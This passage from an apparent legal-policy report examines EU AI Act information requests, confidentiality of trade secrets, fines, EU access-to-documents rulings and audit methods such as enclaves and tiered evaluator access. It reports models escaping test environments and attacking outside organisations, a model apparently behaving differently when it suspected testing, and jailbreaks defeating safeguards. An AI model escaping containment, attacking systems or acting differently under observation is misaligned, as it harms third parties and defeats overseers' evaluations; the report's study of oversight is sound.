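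The Office can also order the company to preserve documents, and can appoint outside experts and auditors. These experts and auditors must be independent, but the implementing regulation's detailed rules on conflicts of interest cover only experts who evaluate models. The Office must share information from this monitoring with the relevant national authorities, so more people may see a trade secret than the company expected.

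A company can end an investigation by offering commitments, which the Office may make binding. If the Office expects to find a breach, it must first send the company its preliminary findings. The company can then see the evidence against it, under terms that protect other companies' business secrets.

### Can a provider refuse because something is a trade secret?

Neither the Trade Secrets Directive nor Article 78 of the AI Act lets a provider withhold information that an authority needs and is entitled to. Annex VII does make a notified body's access to a model subject to trade secret law. That clause is better read as a rule on how to handle the model than as a right to refuse access, because otherwise the same sentence would both grant access and let the provider refuse it.

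A provider can, however, dispute whether the authority is entitled to the information in the first place. Article 78(2) tells authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary", so the company may object that:

- the request cites the wrong legal basis or comes from an authority that doesn't supervise the system
- it covers other products, or years that have nothing to do with the suspected breach
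- the authority could answer its question with less sensitive information
- the authority has asked for source code before trying anything else
- the deadline is too short

Suppose the official investigating the complaint about parents asks in the first letter for the tool's entire source code and every internal message about bias since 2023. The hiring company could reply:

> We enclose the technical documentation for version 3.2, all test reports on career breaks and the logs for the job you named. We have marked the trade secrets in Annex B. You also ask for the source code, but Article 74(13) requires you to try other checks first. We have therefore opened a test account for you, and our head of testing can answer questions on 4 May. If this does not settle the matter, we will show you the code for the ranking model at our office. Our search found 61,000 messages since 2023, so could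 you please tell us which period you need?

The company has handed over everything it doesn't dispute, said what it is withholding, named the condition it relies on and offered the official another way to get an answer. If the official still insists on the code and can explain why the tests were not enough, the company should supply it or go to court.

The company withholds information, by contrast, if it sends the test report without the page on applicants over 55, claims that no such results exist, or describes the ranking model so vaguely that the official doesn't think to ask for more. Even if the missing page contains a genuine trade secret, the authority has received an incomplete or misleading answer, and the company can no longer present its conduct as a disagreement about the law.

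Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may extend a model provider's deadline if the provider asks before it expires and gives good reasons. The Commission will consider whether the delay could harm its investigation. The provider should also check its files before sending them, because the Commission treats documents that it can't open or that contain a virus as not received.

If the company goes to court, it may still have to hand over the information before the judgment. Bringing a case before the Court of Justice doesn't suspend a Commission decision, so the company has to ask the judges separately for a suspension. It has a reasonable argument for one, because a later judgment can't undo the disclosure of a secret.

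Companies can also use objections to delay. Gauci's warning about obstruction is most plausible here, because a company with many lawyers can dispute every line of a request. An official can limit this by asking for narrow items in a sensible order. A request for "the results for applicants over 55 in report T-14" leaves much less to argue about than one for "all documents on fairness".

### What a refusal or a false answer can cost

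For most of a provider's duties on high-risk systems, Article 99 caps the fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These duties include demonstrating compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. The cap for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers is €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the lower figure applies in each case.

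| Company | Refusing to demonstrate compliance | Giving a misleading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small company, €20 million turnover | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| Larger company, €400 million turnover | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Very large company, €10 billion turnover | €300 million | €100 million |

For the company with €400 million in turnover, 3% would be €12 million, so the fixed amount of €15 million applies. If the company has fewer than 750 employees and a balance sheet of no more than €129 million, it could still count as a small mid-cap under the limits in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and its ceiling would then be €12 million.

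Lying may not be cheaper than refusing, even though its maximum fine is lower, because companies usually lie to hide another breach, which has its own fine. When setting a fine, authorities must also consider whether the company acted intentionally and how far it cooperated.

Under Article 101, a model provider that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for any other breach. The article does not limit small companies to the lower of the two figures. A start-up with €20 million in turnover could in theory be fined €15 million, although the fine must be proportionate.

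For systems it supervises, the AI Office can also charge a company for each day it ignores a decision. On the most sensible reading of Article 75c, the limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €10 billion. The Office can reclaim its costs from a company it finds in breach. Article 101 gives the Commission no equally clear power to charge model providers by the day, so a large model company that stalls faces less financial pressure until the Commission imposes a fine.

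The Commission has five years from a breach to fine a model provider, or five years from the end of the breach if it is a continuing one. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. A company that has answered a request should therefore keep an exact copy of what it sent.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web,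 puts the number of recipients at more than thirty.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but that title doesn't make a reply optional. Replying to a simple request is voluntary under Article 75a, which covers systems. Article 91, which covers models, requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. The company should therefore check which article the letter cites.

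Two incidents from the summer of 2026 have become the first big test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In October, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. If so, each company received a formal request even though it had voluntarily shared some documents.

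Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they affected any organisations based in the EU. As of 6 December, its spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

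The Commission can demand information and access to a model without opening proceedings. It opens proceedings to prepare for a possible fine, but doing so does not mean it has found a breach. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes with evidence. The Commission can also close the proceedings without a fine.

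### Does the research exemption cover an escaped agent?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

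The plain wording supports the companies, at least for models that were not yet on sale. There is also a practical argument for the exemption, because developers need to run difficult tests on a dangerous model before release. If each failure could bring a fine, some might test less or keep quiet about what went wrong.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model's attacks on real organisations fit this definition poorly, because neither company planned a trial on those organisations. To deny the exemption on this ground, the Commission would have to argue that a test can become a real-world test by accident.

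A better argument for applying the Act before release is that Article 55's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks extends to a model's development. The word "development" would add little if everything before release were exempt. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can answer that the word would still matter if the duty began at release, because development continues afterward, for example when engineers retrain the model.

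The exemption therefore doesn't apply, by its own terms, if the models were already on the market when they escaped. If they weren't, the Commission could still ask about related models that were on sale. A company that learns during a test that its safeguards can't contain one model should reconsider whether they can contain its others. Both companies also signed the Code of Practice, so they may have to update their Model Reports after the incidents.

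Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This is only weak evidence that the Act applies, because a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that it had to. The Court of Justice would make the final decision on the exemption. Until it rules, refusing to answer would be risky for either company, because the Commission needs the facts about the models and dates to decide whether the exemption applies.

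### Do authorities have the staff to use these powers?

The AI Office has shown that it can send requests quickly, but assessing the answers takes more people, and the Act sets no minimum number of staff. Article 64 requires adequate resources for the Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the annual negotiations over the EU budget. Recital 29 of the Omnibus calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests that the legislators did not consider staffing settled.

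The work involved in a proper evaluation explains why the Code's drafters wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit. The Code suggests that companies allow at least 20 business days for most of their own tests, even though their engineers already know the model. Officials would first have to learn how the model works, then build their own tests and find enough computing power to run them. To evaluate several companies' models at once, the Office would probably depend on outside experts, many of whom have worked for those companies.

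The Omnibus also gave the Office more AI systems to supervise. A national authority that suspects a breach involving one of these systems can ask the Office to intervene, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. National officials can carry out inspections on the Office's behalf, which is more useful for searching a company's premises than for testing a frontier model.

National authorities, whose slow start contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules, have until December 2027 to prepare for Annex III systems. But a country that has barely set up its authority will struggle to hire people who can read a test report on a hiring tool, let alone its source code. Officials must try other checks before they ask for code, but in such a country this condition may rarely matter, because few officials will reach the point of asking.

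Civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has until 2 August 2028, two years after enforcement began, to report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, if they open, will give an earlier indication by showing whether the Office uses its right to examine a model with the same access as the company's employees or relies on what the companies tell it.

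## Protecting secrets once the authority holds them

When the company in the cyberattack example sends its Model Report to the AI Office, it loses control of a complete copy. Officials may keep that copy for years. In that time, a journalist or a rival may ask to see it, another company's lawyers may find it in a case file, and hackers may try to steal it.

### What Article 78 requires

*Article 78* (Future of Life Institute) requires authorities, notified bodies and "any other natural or legal person" involved in applying the Act to keep confidential what they learn in their work. That last group includes an outside expert who tests a model and an equality body that reads the hiring tool's file. The article protects investigations, legal proceedings and public security as well as trade secrets, so an authority may have to withhold a document even when the company doesn't mind its release.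 According to *Recital 167* (European Commission), the aim is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. An official in one country will hesitate to share a file with a colleague in another who might leak it.

Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, which also limits how much they can lose. They must protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, but the article doesn't say how strong these must be. The Code of Practice specifies what kind of attacker a company must be able to keep away from its model weights, whereas Article 78 sets no comparable standard for an authority that obtains a copy of them.

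Authorities must also delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. For the complaint about career breaks, that could be when the case ends, including any appeal. The AI Office can justify keeping a Model Report much longer, because it supervises the model for as long as the model is on sale and may need the report as evidence after that. Article 78 doesn't require an authority to tell the company when it deletes data, so the company should ask for written confirmation.

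Police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own high-risk systems get stronger protection. Their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only officials with security clearance may read it or any copy. A private company has no such right, but it can offer to let officials read the most sensitive material on the company's computers, so that the authority holds no copy that could leak.

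Article 78 still lets authorities warn each other and the public about a dangerous system, and it doesn't override duties to provide information under national criminal law. A warning seldom needs to reveal a trade secret. For example, "do not use version 3.2 to recruit nurses" is enough for employers to act on.

The Commission and member states may also share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU with which they have an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. A US regulator could therefore receive information that an American model company gave the Commission. The article doesn't require anyone to notify the company first.

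### Requests from the public

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 lets any EU citizen, and any person or company based in the EU, request documents that an EU institution holds, including those it received from companies. Requesters don't have to give a reason, so a company's rivals can use this right too. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the AI Act, references to the AI Office mean the Commission, so the right almost certainly extends to Model Reports. Files that only a national authority holds, such as the hiring tool's, fall under national law. In Finland, for example, official documents are public unless a law provides otherwise (Mylly, 2023, *Transparent AI?*).

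Under Article 4(2) of the regulation, the institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". The same test applies if disclosure would undermine an investigation. If the exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest.

A separate exception for public security has no public interest override, so it matters how the company labels a passage. If the company marks a description of the best way around its monitor only as a trade secret, a strong enough public interest could require the Commission to release it. But if the Commission accepts that releasing the description would endanger public security, it has to refuse.

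The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer a request and can extend that period. It consults the company unless the answer is obvious. A requester who gets a full or partial refusal can ask the Commission's Secretariat-General to review it, and can then go to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, or to the European Ombudsman. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)266* (2024) reports 7,274 initial requests and 599 requests for review in 2023, about one for every twelve initial requests.

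### The lie-detector case

The EU courts have already applied these rules to documents about an AI system. In 2016 the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages EU research grants, agreed to fund iBorderCtrl, a project whose software was meant to question travellers at the border and detect lies from their facial expressions. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist, asked for documents on the project's approval and development, including a report by its ethics adviser. REA released some of the material and withheld the rest to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

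In December 2021 the General Court partly annulled that decision (T-158/19). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the case, REA had failed to answer the part of the request about the project's approval. It had also withheld passages on general questions that would arise whatever the system's design, which commercial interests did not justify. Those interests did justify withholding the project's own technical solutions and the assessments of its specific legal and ethical implications.

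The participants had classified their documents as confidential, and the rules on research funding required REA to respect this. The court treated the classification as a sign that the contents were sensitive, but not as sufficient, so REA still had to examine each document individually.

Breyer appealed because the General Court had found no overriding public interest in disclosing the passages that REA had rightly withheld. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 (C-135/22 P), but its reasoning favours openness more than the result does. According to DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, the Court of Justice found two errors in the earlier judgment. The General Court had thought it relevant that EU institutions and member states could obtain information about the project's results, but the Court of Justice held that confidential access for institutions is no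 substitute for public access. The General Court had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights, but having that duty doesn't prove that they complied with it.

Neither error changed the outcome. Karathanasis reports in *EU iBorderCtrl* that the Court of Justice considered the public interest to concern possible future use of the technology at borders, and that publishing the project's results would satisfy that interest. Public funding alone was too general a reason for disclosure.

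ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group, called the judgment disappointing in its statement *EU*. Patrick Breyer's *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* points out that the case had already forced the release of many documents, in full or redacted. But almost five years passed between his request and the final judgment, and few people would still be using the same language model after that long.

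### The medicines cases

A company that wants to sell a medicine across the EU usually has to send its test results to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In January 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against companies in two cases where they had tried to stop the agency from releasing such results. *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (C-175/18 P) concerned a clinical trial of a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. *MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet International v EMA* (C-178/18 P) concerned toxicology tests of a veterinary medicine.

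The companies had argued that the agency must presume each report to be confidential in its entirety. The court held that an institution may rely on such a presumption for some kinds of document, but can instead read the document and decide passage by passage. The companies should also have explained to the agency, before it decided, how releasing particular passages would harm them. A general warning that competitors might misuse the data was not enough.

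The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2024), on contracts for COVID-19 vaccines, refers to the usual test, under which the risk of harm must be foreseeable and "not purely hypothetical". Companies can meet this test, as in a later case about technical data on BioNTech's vaccine (T-623/22), where the company's commercial interests prevailed. Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* describes this as a rare result and notes that an appeal is pending.

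Requesters have done best when they could rely on more than a general public interest. Morvillo's *General Court Orders Disclosure of Glyphosate-related Scientific Studies* discusses a 2019 ruling in favour of people seeking studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. A 2006 regulation presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, so the court did not have to weigh the manufacturers' interests against it. The AI Act has no such presumption for information about dangerous models.

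The public interest also prevailed in a dispute over harmonised standards for toys. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release Harmonised Standards* announced in 2024 that the court had annulled the Commission's refusal to release them. The court reasoned that these standards form part of EU law, which people must be able to read. That reasoning should help applicants who were refused access to the harmonised standards under the AI Act, but not those seeking a Model Report, which is not law.

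### How the rulings might apply to a Model Report

None of these judgments concerns the AI Act, so what follows is inference. For the cyberattack company's report, the Commission's answer to a public request might look like this:

| Part of the report | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General description of how the company assesses risk | Release | Much the same for any developer |
| Test results and the release limit | Probably release | A rival could not rebuild anything from them |
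| The monitor's 14 signals | Withhold | Commercial harm is specific and foreseeable |
| The best way around the safeguards | Withhold while it works | Public security |
| Development plans for the next six months | Withhold until they are out of date | A rival could adjust its own plans |

The Commission could not withhold the whole report merely because the company had marked it "confidential" or because Article 78 protects trade secrets. In *Breyer*, a legal duty of confidentiality did not remove the need for an individual examination. The Commission might instead argue for a general presumption against disclosure covering all Model Reports, like those the courts have allowed for its cartel and state aid files, but the courts would have to accept it first. While the Commission is investigating a company, it also has a good chance of refusing access to protect the investigation, so anyone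 who wants the documents about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents may have to wait.

A requester would have a stronger public-interest argument than Breyer had, because his case concerned a research project and a Model Report concerns a product that people already use. The company could not reply that the AI Office has read everything, since *Breyer* distinguishes access for institutions from access for the public. Its best reply would be that it has already published a summary with the test, the limit and the result. A company that wrote only that it "tested extensively" would find that harder to argue.

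### What an accused company may see

A company that faces a fine is entitled to see the evidence, which may include another company's secrets. Suppose the Commission accuses the cyberattack company of setting its release limit too high and cites a rival's Framework, which sets a much lower limit for a similar test. The accused company wants to read the Framework to check whether the two tests are comparable, but the rival doesn't want it to.

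In cases against model providers, the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 lets a company's outside advisers see more than the company itself. Once the company has received the preliminary findings, it can obtain the documents they mention, with secrets redacted. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it has named in advance can read the documents without redactions, either electronically or at the Commission's premises, but they may not tell the company what the secret passages contain. The company and its advisers may use the documents only for that case and related proceedings under the Act. In exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers, and neither they nor the company can see its internal papers.

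Advisers may join the accused company or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years after it, but they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. They also may not ask the client's engineers about the details, even though those engineers are best able to compare the two tests. The advisers have one week to request a version that the client can read, and the Commission will grant it only if the defence cannot do without it.

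Anyone who volunteers documents for such a case accepts that the accused company's side may gain access to them this way. A small company that complains about its model supplier should therefore leave its own secrets out of the complaint if it can.

Article 75d in EUR-Lex's text of the Omnibus covers the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It provides for access "under the terms of a negotiated disclosure", which means the parties try to agree on who may read what, and the Office decides if they can't. The article doesn't require outside advisers, though the Commission may adopt more detailed rules. Under both procedures, authorities may disclose whatever is necessary to prove a breach, so a company can't count on keeping a secret out of a case that depends on it.

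### Published decisions

Article 75d also requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, including the names of the parties, the main content and any penalty. The Office must take account of the parties' interest in confidentiality. For example, it could disclose that the provider of a hiring tool raised its error limit after seeing the test results, but leave out the model's inputs.

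In cases against model providers, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to identify the secrets in a decision. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, or thinks the interest in disclosure outweighs it, it must tell the company, which then has one week to object. The Commission can reject the objection in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. The company can use that week to ask the EU courts to suspend the disclosure, but it will hardly have time to work out why the passage is secret if it hasn't already.

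### Outside experts and stolen copies

An outside expert who evaluates a model for the Commission may learn more about it than most of the developer's staff. The Commission checks the expert's independence and security at the start, and may end the appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence or if their security lapses. Article 78's duties to protect and delete data also apply to experts.

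These rules cover the period before and during the evaluation. The implementing regulation doesn't stop an expert from joining a rival a month after the evaluation ends. It doesn't require the expert to report the move either, although advisers with access to a case file must report theirs. The duty of confidentiality continues, but a developer would struggle to prove that a former evaluator got an idea from its model. Stricter rules would also make evaluators harder to recruit, because few people can test frontier models and most of them want to work in the industry again.

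Theft is a realistic danger. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for their COVID-19 vaccine, and some of these appeared online a few weeks later. The AI Office will hold Frameworks and Model Reports from all the leading developers that signed the Code, so one successful attack could expose several companies at once. A company keeps its trade secret and can sue if a single thief has a copy, but it probably loses the secret if the details spread across the internet.

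The EU must compensate companies for damage its institutions cause unlawfully. The company has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, and that the breach caused it a loss. A break-in by skilled hackers doesn't prove that the authority's security was inadequate, but claims can succeed when officials are careless. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half the losses of Stanley Adams, an informant who had exposed the drug company Roche, because the Commission had failed to protect his identity.

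### Marking a document before sending it

A provider can improve its position on most of these routes before it submits a document. The Commission can require each of the following steps in formal proceedings against a model provider. A provider should take them for any sensitive document it sends to an authority, because a public request for the document may arrive long before any proceedings.

The provider should first mark the exact confidential passages, not whole pages, and say who must not see them. A development plan may be secret from competitors, while an outside evaluator's report may contain the evaluator's secrets as well as the provider's.

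The provider must then justify each marking. An entry for the cyberattack company's plans could read:

> Section 9, paragraphs 2 to 6, should be kept confidential from other developers and the public to protect our commercial interests. These paragraphs give release dates and planned capabilities up to June 2027, and a competitor could use them to bring its own release forward. Most of the harm ends once we announce the products, so please consult us again after that date. The public version can describe these paragraphs as "Our development plans for the next six months."

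The entry identifies the harm and who could cause it, as the medicines cases require, and makes clear that the harm will end. An official with 15 working days to answer a request can use it almost unchanged. If the entry were only "Disclosure would seriously damage our business", the official would have to guess how.

The provider also prepares a non-confidential version with every redaction visible and briefly described. If the provider doesn't justify its confidentiality claims or supply this version by the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, even if it is a real secret.

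Finally, the provider and the authority should agree on how to transfer the document. Providers must normally send documents to the Commission digitally, with a qualified electronic signature, the EU's most secure type. For live access through an API, the Commission decides the method and duration but may first invite the provider to suggest alternatives. The provider should propose encryption, named recipients and an end date. It should also ask the authority to report any breach promptly, since Article 78 doesn't require this.

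### Does the Act favour secrecy too much?

Spina Alì and Yu (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, argue that the proposed AI Act "unreasonably privileges" confidentiality over transparency. They say citizens can control public decisions only if they can read the documents public agencies hold. They think this matters more for AI than for human decisions because a prejudiced bank employee affects some applicants, while software can repeat the same bias across thousands of files a day, and the victims have fewer ways to discover and correct it. They propose access on demand, modelled on the rules for medicines, with a proportionality test that weighs the public interest against trade secrets.

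Under such a scheme, a researcher could ask for the hiring tool's test results by age group. The authority would consult the provider, remove the details a competitor could use, and release the rest.

Mylly is less worried about the confidentiality rule. She argues that trade secrets may block access less than the rule suggests, because some of the documentation doesn't qualify as secret, trade secret law has exceptions, and laws on access to documents also apply. The *Breyer* judgment, issued a few months after her article, supports her on the last point, though Breyer's five-year wait shows that a right of access may be of little use in practice.

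Spina Alì and Yu examined the Commission's 2021 proposal, and Mylly mainly examined the Council's draft of December 2022. Unlike the 2021 proposal, the final Act gives the public a right to an explanation, a right to complain to an authority and a summary of training content. It also tightens secrecy by requiring authorities to request only the information they strictly need, secure it and delete it, duties that were not in the 2021 confidentiality article. None of these changes created access on demand, so the articles' central criticism still applies.

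The strongest objection to copying the medicines model is that drug companies have other protection, while AI developers often have only secrecy. Patents keep much of a drug's value safe after its trial data become public, as do rules that stop competitors from using those data to get their own products approved. Publishing the details of an AI safeguard can also help people defeat it, and publishing a drug trial carries no similar risk. Developers might write less candid reports if they expected the public to read them, and the AI Office, which is already short of staff, would have to check every passage before publication.

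Redaction addresses much of this, but not the objections about candour and staff. A narrower scheme might address those too, if it entitled people to a fixed list of items, such as the limit, the result and the error rate for each group, and officials did not have to review the whole file for each request.

Releasing the files that authorities hold would reach few high-risk systems. The medicines agency holds test results because companies need its approval before they can sell. The maker of a hiring tool checks its own compliance and keeps the technical documentation itself, so the authority has nothing to release until an official asks for the file.

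## Showing that a safety claim is true without revealing the method

A secret that never leaves the provider can't leak from an authority's files. An assessor who checks whether the hiring tool wrongly downgrades fewer than 0.5% of applications needs to be sure of that number, but may not need a copy of the tool. The assessor may be an official, a notified body or an outside evaluator, and has several methods to choose from:

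| Method | What the assessor learns | What stays hidden | What people must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection at the provider's premises | Whatever the provider shows | Little from the inspector, but no copy leaves the building | That the provider shows the real system | Staff time on both sides |
| Outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement | The evaluator sees the details, others only the conclusions | The details, from the authority and the public | The evaluator's independence and discretion | Fees and weeks of work |
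| Access through an interface | How the model responds, and any internals the provider opens up | Usually the weights and code | That the interface leads to the real model | Setting up and supervising access |
| Secure hardware that runs an agreed test | A signed test result | The model from the assessor, the test from the provider | The chip's manufacturer | Slower and more expensive computing |
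| Commitment (a fingerprint of a file) | That the file hasn't changed | The file's contents | Standard cryptography | Almost nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a calculation gave a stated result | The model's weights | Cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Many times the normal computing |

### What outputs can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares different kinds of access an assessor can have. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the assessor can also inspect the model's weights and the values it computes on the way to an answer, and can retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code and the company's own test results.

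An assessor can answer many questions about the hiring tool with only black-box access, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a career break, or by comparing error rates by age. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Testers can easily query an AI system repeatedly, they don't have to understand how it works, and the results reflect how it would behave in practice.

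Outputs are weaker evidence that a model can't do something. If testers can't get the model in the cyberattack example to break into a network, they may not have found the right request. With white-box access, they could use the model's internals to search for such a request, or retrain the model briefly to see what a thief could do with stolen weights. Casper and colleagues therefore consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit, though it can still be the minimum.

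The Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs and outputs, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
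| 2 | Some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities |
| 3 | Full internals, the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They match these levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. On that reading, a company can meet the Code's lowest standard without giving access to any internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to internals, source code and training data as highly limited and still at the developer's discretion.

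### Inspections, interfaces and outside evaluators

A reading room is often enough for a few pages of very sensitive text. An official could sit at the cyberattack company's office, read how the monitor combines its 14 signals, question the engineer who built it and leave without a copy. But the company chooses what to put on the screen. Officials can reduce this problem by asking for documents by name and version and comparing them with material they already hold.

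An interface suits repeated testing. The company sets permissions for each evaluator, for example:

> Five named testers may use the model without its safeguards until 30 June. They may read its reasoning and see word probabilities, but may not retrain it or download its weights. Their accounts close automatically, and we log every request.

Even these permissions reveal something about the method. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could work out details of a model's architecture from the word probabilities. The company can also see in the log which questions the testers asked, so the testers can't safely reuse those questions for its next model.

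Outside evaluators can see much more than the public if they keep the details confidential. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions.

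The public then has to trust the evaluator, so it matters who controls the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. An open letter with more than 100 signatures, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A contract could satisfy both sides if it let the company point out trade secrets before publication but not change any conclusions, and required the evaluator to mark any omissions in the report.

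Better contracts would not settle every doubt. Aswad (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Huo (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) reports questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### Tests before release

Government institutes have tested models before release since 2024. In November of that year, the US and UK institutes published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) defeated the safeguards that the US institute tested. The institute could tell this from the model's answers, without learning how the safeguards worked.

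Other questions were harder to answer this way. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, compared with the Code's 20 business days. Apollo found that the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, and could not rule out that this partly explained its low rate of deception. More days of the same questions might not have settled this, but access to the model's internals might have helped.

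### Secure hardware that signs the result

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated and encrypted area that even the computer's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a model when the provider won't show its weights and the auditor won't show its questions:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and questions.
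2. The enclave starts from published software, and the chip signs a statement of what it has loaded. The provider and the auditor both check this statement.
3. The provider sends its model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. The chip signs the result together with fingerprints of the model and the test, and the signed record goes into a public log.
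5. If the provider later serves the model from an enclave, customers can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

The auditor learns the score but not the weights. The provider never sees the questions, so it can't train the next version on them. This arrangement would suit a private collection of red-team prompts.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced fewer than two tokens (pieces of words) a second, while an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU) outside an enclave produced 202. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs that support enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full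 one, so an auditor should ask whether the tested version is the one on sale.

Everyone must trust the manufacturer. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this approach only shifts trust to the manufacturer's keys and software and to the chip's resistance to physical snooping. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers makes a false result less likely, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, but it also lets a single compromised chip leak the model.

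In a 2024 trial, the non-profit OpenMined ran such a test with Anthropic and the UK institute, using a small public model and public questions. The trial showed that two parties could combine their files in an enclave without showing them to each other, but it produced no evidence about a frontier model. Companies may install the necessary equipment for other reasons, such as protecting model weights from theft. Partly for that purpose, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described how to process data so that only servers verified as trustworthy can read it.

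### Fixing the model and the test plan in advance

Under every method described so far, a company could have one model tested and sell another. A cryptographic commitment makes this detectable. The company runs a file, such as the model's weights, through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint. Changing a single number in the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The company can publish the fingerprint without revealing the file.

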